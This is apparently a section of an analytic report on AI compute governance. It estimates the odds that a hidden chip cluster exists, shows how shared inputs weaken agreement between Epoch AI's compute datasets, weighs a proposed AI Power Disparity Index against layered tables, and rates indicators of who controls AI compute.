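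If the three searches are independent, the new odds are 0.25 × 0.06, which gives a 1.5% chance that the cluster exists. But the searches probably aren't independent. An owner who wants to avoid attention might buy an old factory through a subsidiary, put the cooling equipment indoors and generate power on site, which would make all three searches less effective.

Suppose half of the possible owners would try hard to hide the cluster. The permit search misses their clusters 70% of the time, the image search 45% and the power search 85%. For other owners, the figures are 10%, 5% and 15%. The averages are the same as in the table, but the chance that all three searches miss a real cluster rises from 5% to 13%. In the extreme case, where the permit and power searches find no cluster that the image search misses, the likelihood ratio is 0.28.

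| Starting probability | Independent searches | Half of owners hide | Only the images count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 6% | 14% | 22% |

An analyst who started at 20% could reasonably report about 4%, with a range of 1.5–6.5% under different assumptions about how dependent the searches are. Treating them as independent would make the analyst much too confident. The last column also applies to a country that publishes neither permits nor power filings, if images work as well there.

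If half of owners hide, almost all of the remaining 4% probability comes from owners who are hiding, so repeating the same searches would achieve little. Chip serial numbers, a former employee's testimony or the reseller's bank records would be more useful, because such an owner can't easily control them. If a new tip were ten times as likely with a hidden cluster as without one, it would raise the probability from 4% to about 29%. If inspectors found most of the missing chips in ordinary data centers, the probability would fall to nearly zero.

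The answer would differ for smaller or newer clusters. With the chips Epoch AI projects for Google's fifth Omaha building, 100,000 H100e would need only about 20 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that on the order of a million chips have no traceable owner, which they use as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That many chips would be enough for ten clusters of this size, but the estimate is very weak evidence that even one exists.

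### When datasets share their inputs

Public estimates of AI compute have the same problem of dependence. Epoch AI's datasets of chip sales, owners, data centers and users often agree, but many of the estimates borrow inputs from one another:

| Estimate | What it borrows | From |
|---|---|---|
| Chip types at many data centers | What the owner was buying a quarter earlier | Ownership estimates |
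| Chips owned by xAI | Capacity of the Colossus sites | Data center estimates |
| Chips used by OpenAI | Power per server, and Nvidia's mix of chips | Data center and sales estimates |
| Chips used by Anthropic | Size of the Project Rainier campus in Indiana | Data center estimates |
| Chips used by DeepMind and Meta's laboratory | Total chips owned by the parent company | Ownership estimates |
| Share of world compute in the data center dataset | World total | Sales estimates |

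Suppose an analyst estimates the compute at one of OpenAI's sites from its power and finds that the result fits the estimate for OpenAI as a whole. Both calculations use the factor of 1.14 for other IT equipment. If the true factor is 1.25, both results are about 10% too high but still agree. Comparing them could therefore expose an error in OpenAI's power figure but not an error in the factor.

Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025. Applying the compute per megawatt of OpenAI's Abilene site to CoreWeave's 850 MW gives 734,000, which is 6% lower. This agreement is weak evidence for the estimate because CoreWeave and Abilene use similar Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI makes similar assumptions about their power. CoreWeave's reported revenue provides a better check because it comes from the company's accounts, although the comparison still relies on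 assumed rental prices.

A simple formula shows how much dependence matters. If n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three estimates with a correlation of 0.6 count as only 3 ÷ 2.2, or about 1.4, independent estimates, so three datasets that agree can be little better than one. The 0.6 is only an example, because nobody has measured the correlation between Epoch AI's datasets.

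All the datasets also count compute in H100e. Epoch AI notes that the conversion is most accurate when chips are used to train models, so a comparison of how many customers two companies can serve may be wrong even if every chip count is right. Adding more estimates in H100e would not reduce this error. A developer's model scores or the terms of its leases are a more independent check, because neither depends on the conversion.

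### One index or a separate row for each layer?

Some researchers want to combine many indicators into a single measure of power. The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would track how AI shifts power among technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. It is still a framework. Its designers recommend that a panel of experts choose the indicators using the Delphi method, in which they answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one.

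The framework draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who treated power as a relationship between two parties. It describes each relationship by what resources one party has, how it can use them, which of the other's actions it can affect, how much more or less likely it can make those actions, and what each side stands to lose. In SpaceX's power over Anthropic, for example, the resource is the chips that Anthropic rents, and SpaceX can use it by giving notice that it will end the lease. Doing so would affect how much research Anthropic can do and how many customers it can serve, but not directly how Claude behaves. SpaceX could also lose the rent that Anthropic pays, unless it found another tenant.

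This is more informative than counting SpaceX's chips, because the count doesn't include the cost of using the power. The designers also accept that one number can't describe a company's total power, and they plan to publish detailed profiles alongside any summary.

Politicians and journalists are more likely to notice a single summary score than a table, and a fixed method for calculating it makes it easier to compare one year with the next. The Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, helped persuade governments to look beyond income. An AI index could similarly draw attention to universities and the public, which a table of chips and contracts leaves out.

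The difficulty is choosing the weights. The example below scores three companies on chips owned, chips used and their best released model. For chips, the leader gets 100 and a company with none gets 0. For models, the best Epoch Capabilities Index score gets 100 and Mistral's gets 0. OpenAI and Anthropic own so few chips that they score about 0 for ownership:

| Company | Chips owned | Chips used | Best model | Equal weights | Weights of 10%, 30% and 60% |
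|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 100 | 91 | 73 | 88 | 81 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 100 | 96 | 65 | 88 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 68 | 100 | 56 | 80 |

With equal weights, Google is far ahead. If the model score counts for most of the total, OpenAI leads and Anthropic almost catches up with Google. Both sets of weights are defensible, and no measurement can show which is right. The example also mixes chip estimates from December 2025 with model scores from September 2026, and a reader who saw only the final score would not notice the difference in dates.

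Averaging can also hide a complete lack of power in one layer behind strength in another. A developer with excellent researchers but no access to chips could get a respectable average even though it can't run a frontier model. The Human Development Index partly avoids this by multiplying its components instead of adding them, so a very low score on one pulls down the whole result. Multiplying wouldn't work here, because OpenAI and Anthropic would score close to zero merely for renting their chips.

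A table with a separate row for each layer requires no weights and shows where the evidence conflicts. But readers still have to combine the rows, and they may do so carelessly or with unstated weights. The table is better for a particular decision, such as whether a government should worry about a supplier cutting off a developer, because only a few rows matter. An index could still be useful for tracking broad changes over many years, provided its publisher also releases the components and shows how the ranking changes with other weights.

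### Rating the indicators

The five tests can be applied to all the indicators in the same way. "Good" means that an indicator does well on a test, and the notes give the main reason for each rating:

| Indicator | Measures control? | Accuracy | Speed | Hard to fake? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and ownership | Fair: owners, not users | Fair: known errors of 7% to nearly 80% | Fair: quarterly, before chips are running | Good for revenue, poor for hidden buyers | Poor: many other estimates use them |
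| Satellite images and permits | Fair: operators, rarely users | Fair: power usually within a factor of 1.4 | Good: often visible before opening | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | Good for power, fair for compute |
| Energy contracts and filings | Poor: mainly who can cut the power | Poor: requests far exceed use | Good: often years early | Good for binding contracts, poor for requests | Good until converted to H100e |
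| Cloud market shares | Poor: revenue from all cloud services | Poor as a guide to AI use | Good: within weeks | Fair: based on company revenue | Fair: some revenue counts twice |
| Estimates of chip use | Good: who directs the chips | Fair: about 25–60% either way | Poor: nine months late | Fair: some rest on claims to investors | Poor: many borrowed inputs |
| Contracts and legal powers | Good: who can stop or replace whom | Good if complete, poor if a clause is missing | Fair: terms can change within months | Good in compulsory filings | Good: separate legal documents |
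| Movements of researchers | Poor: who could build, not who decides | Poor: few staff lists to check against | Fair: weeks to over a year | Poor: people can leave profiles unchanged | Fair: a few companies supply most data |
| Model releases | Good for capability and release decisions | Good for released models | Fair: unreleased models may be months ahead | Good for private tests, poor for hidden models | Good, except after distillation |

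Combining indicators works best when they have different weaknesses. Chip ownership data and estimates of chip use share so many inputs that an error in one often affects the other. An analyst studying a single developer would usually learn more by combining its contracts, which show who can take away its chips, with its model releases, which show what it can do with them. If the two seem to conflict, as when a developer with little secure compute releases a leading model, the analyst can investigate whether the developer used its compute unusually well, distilled another model or has a supplier that nobody has identified.
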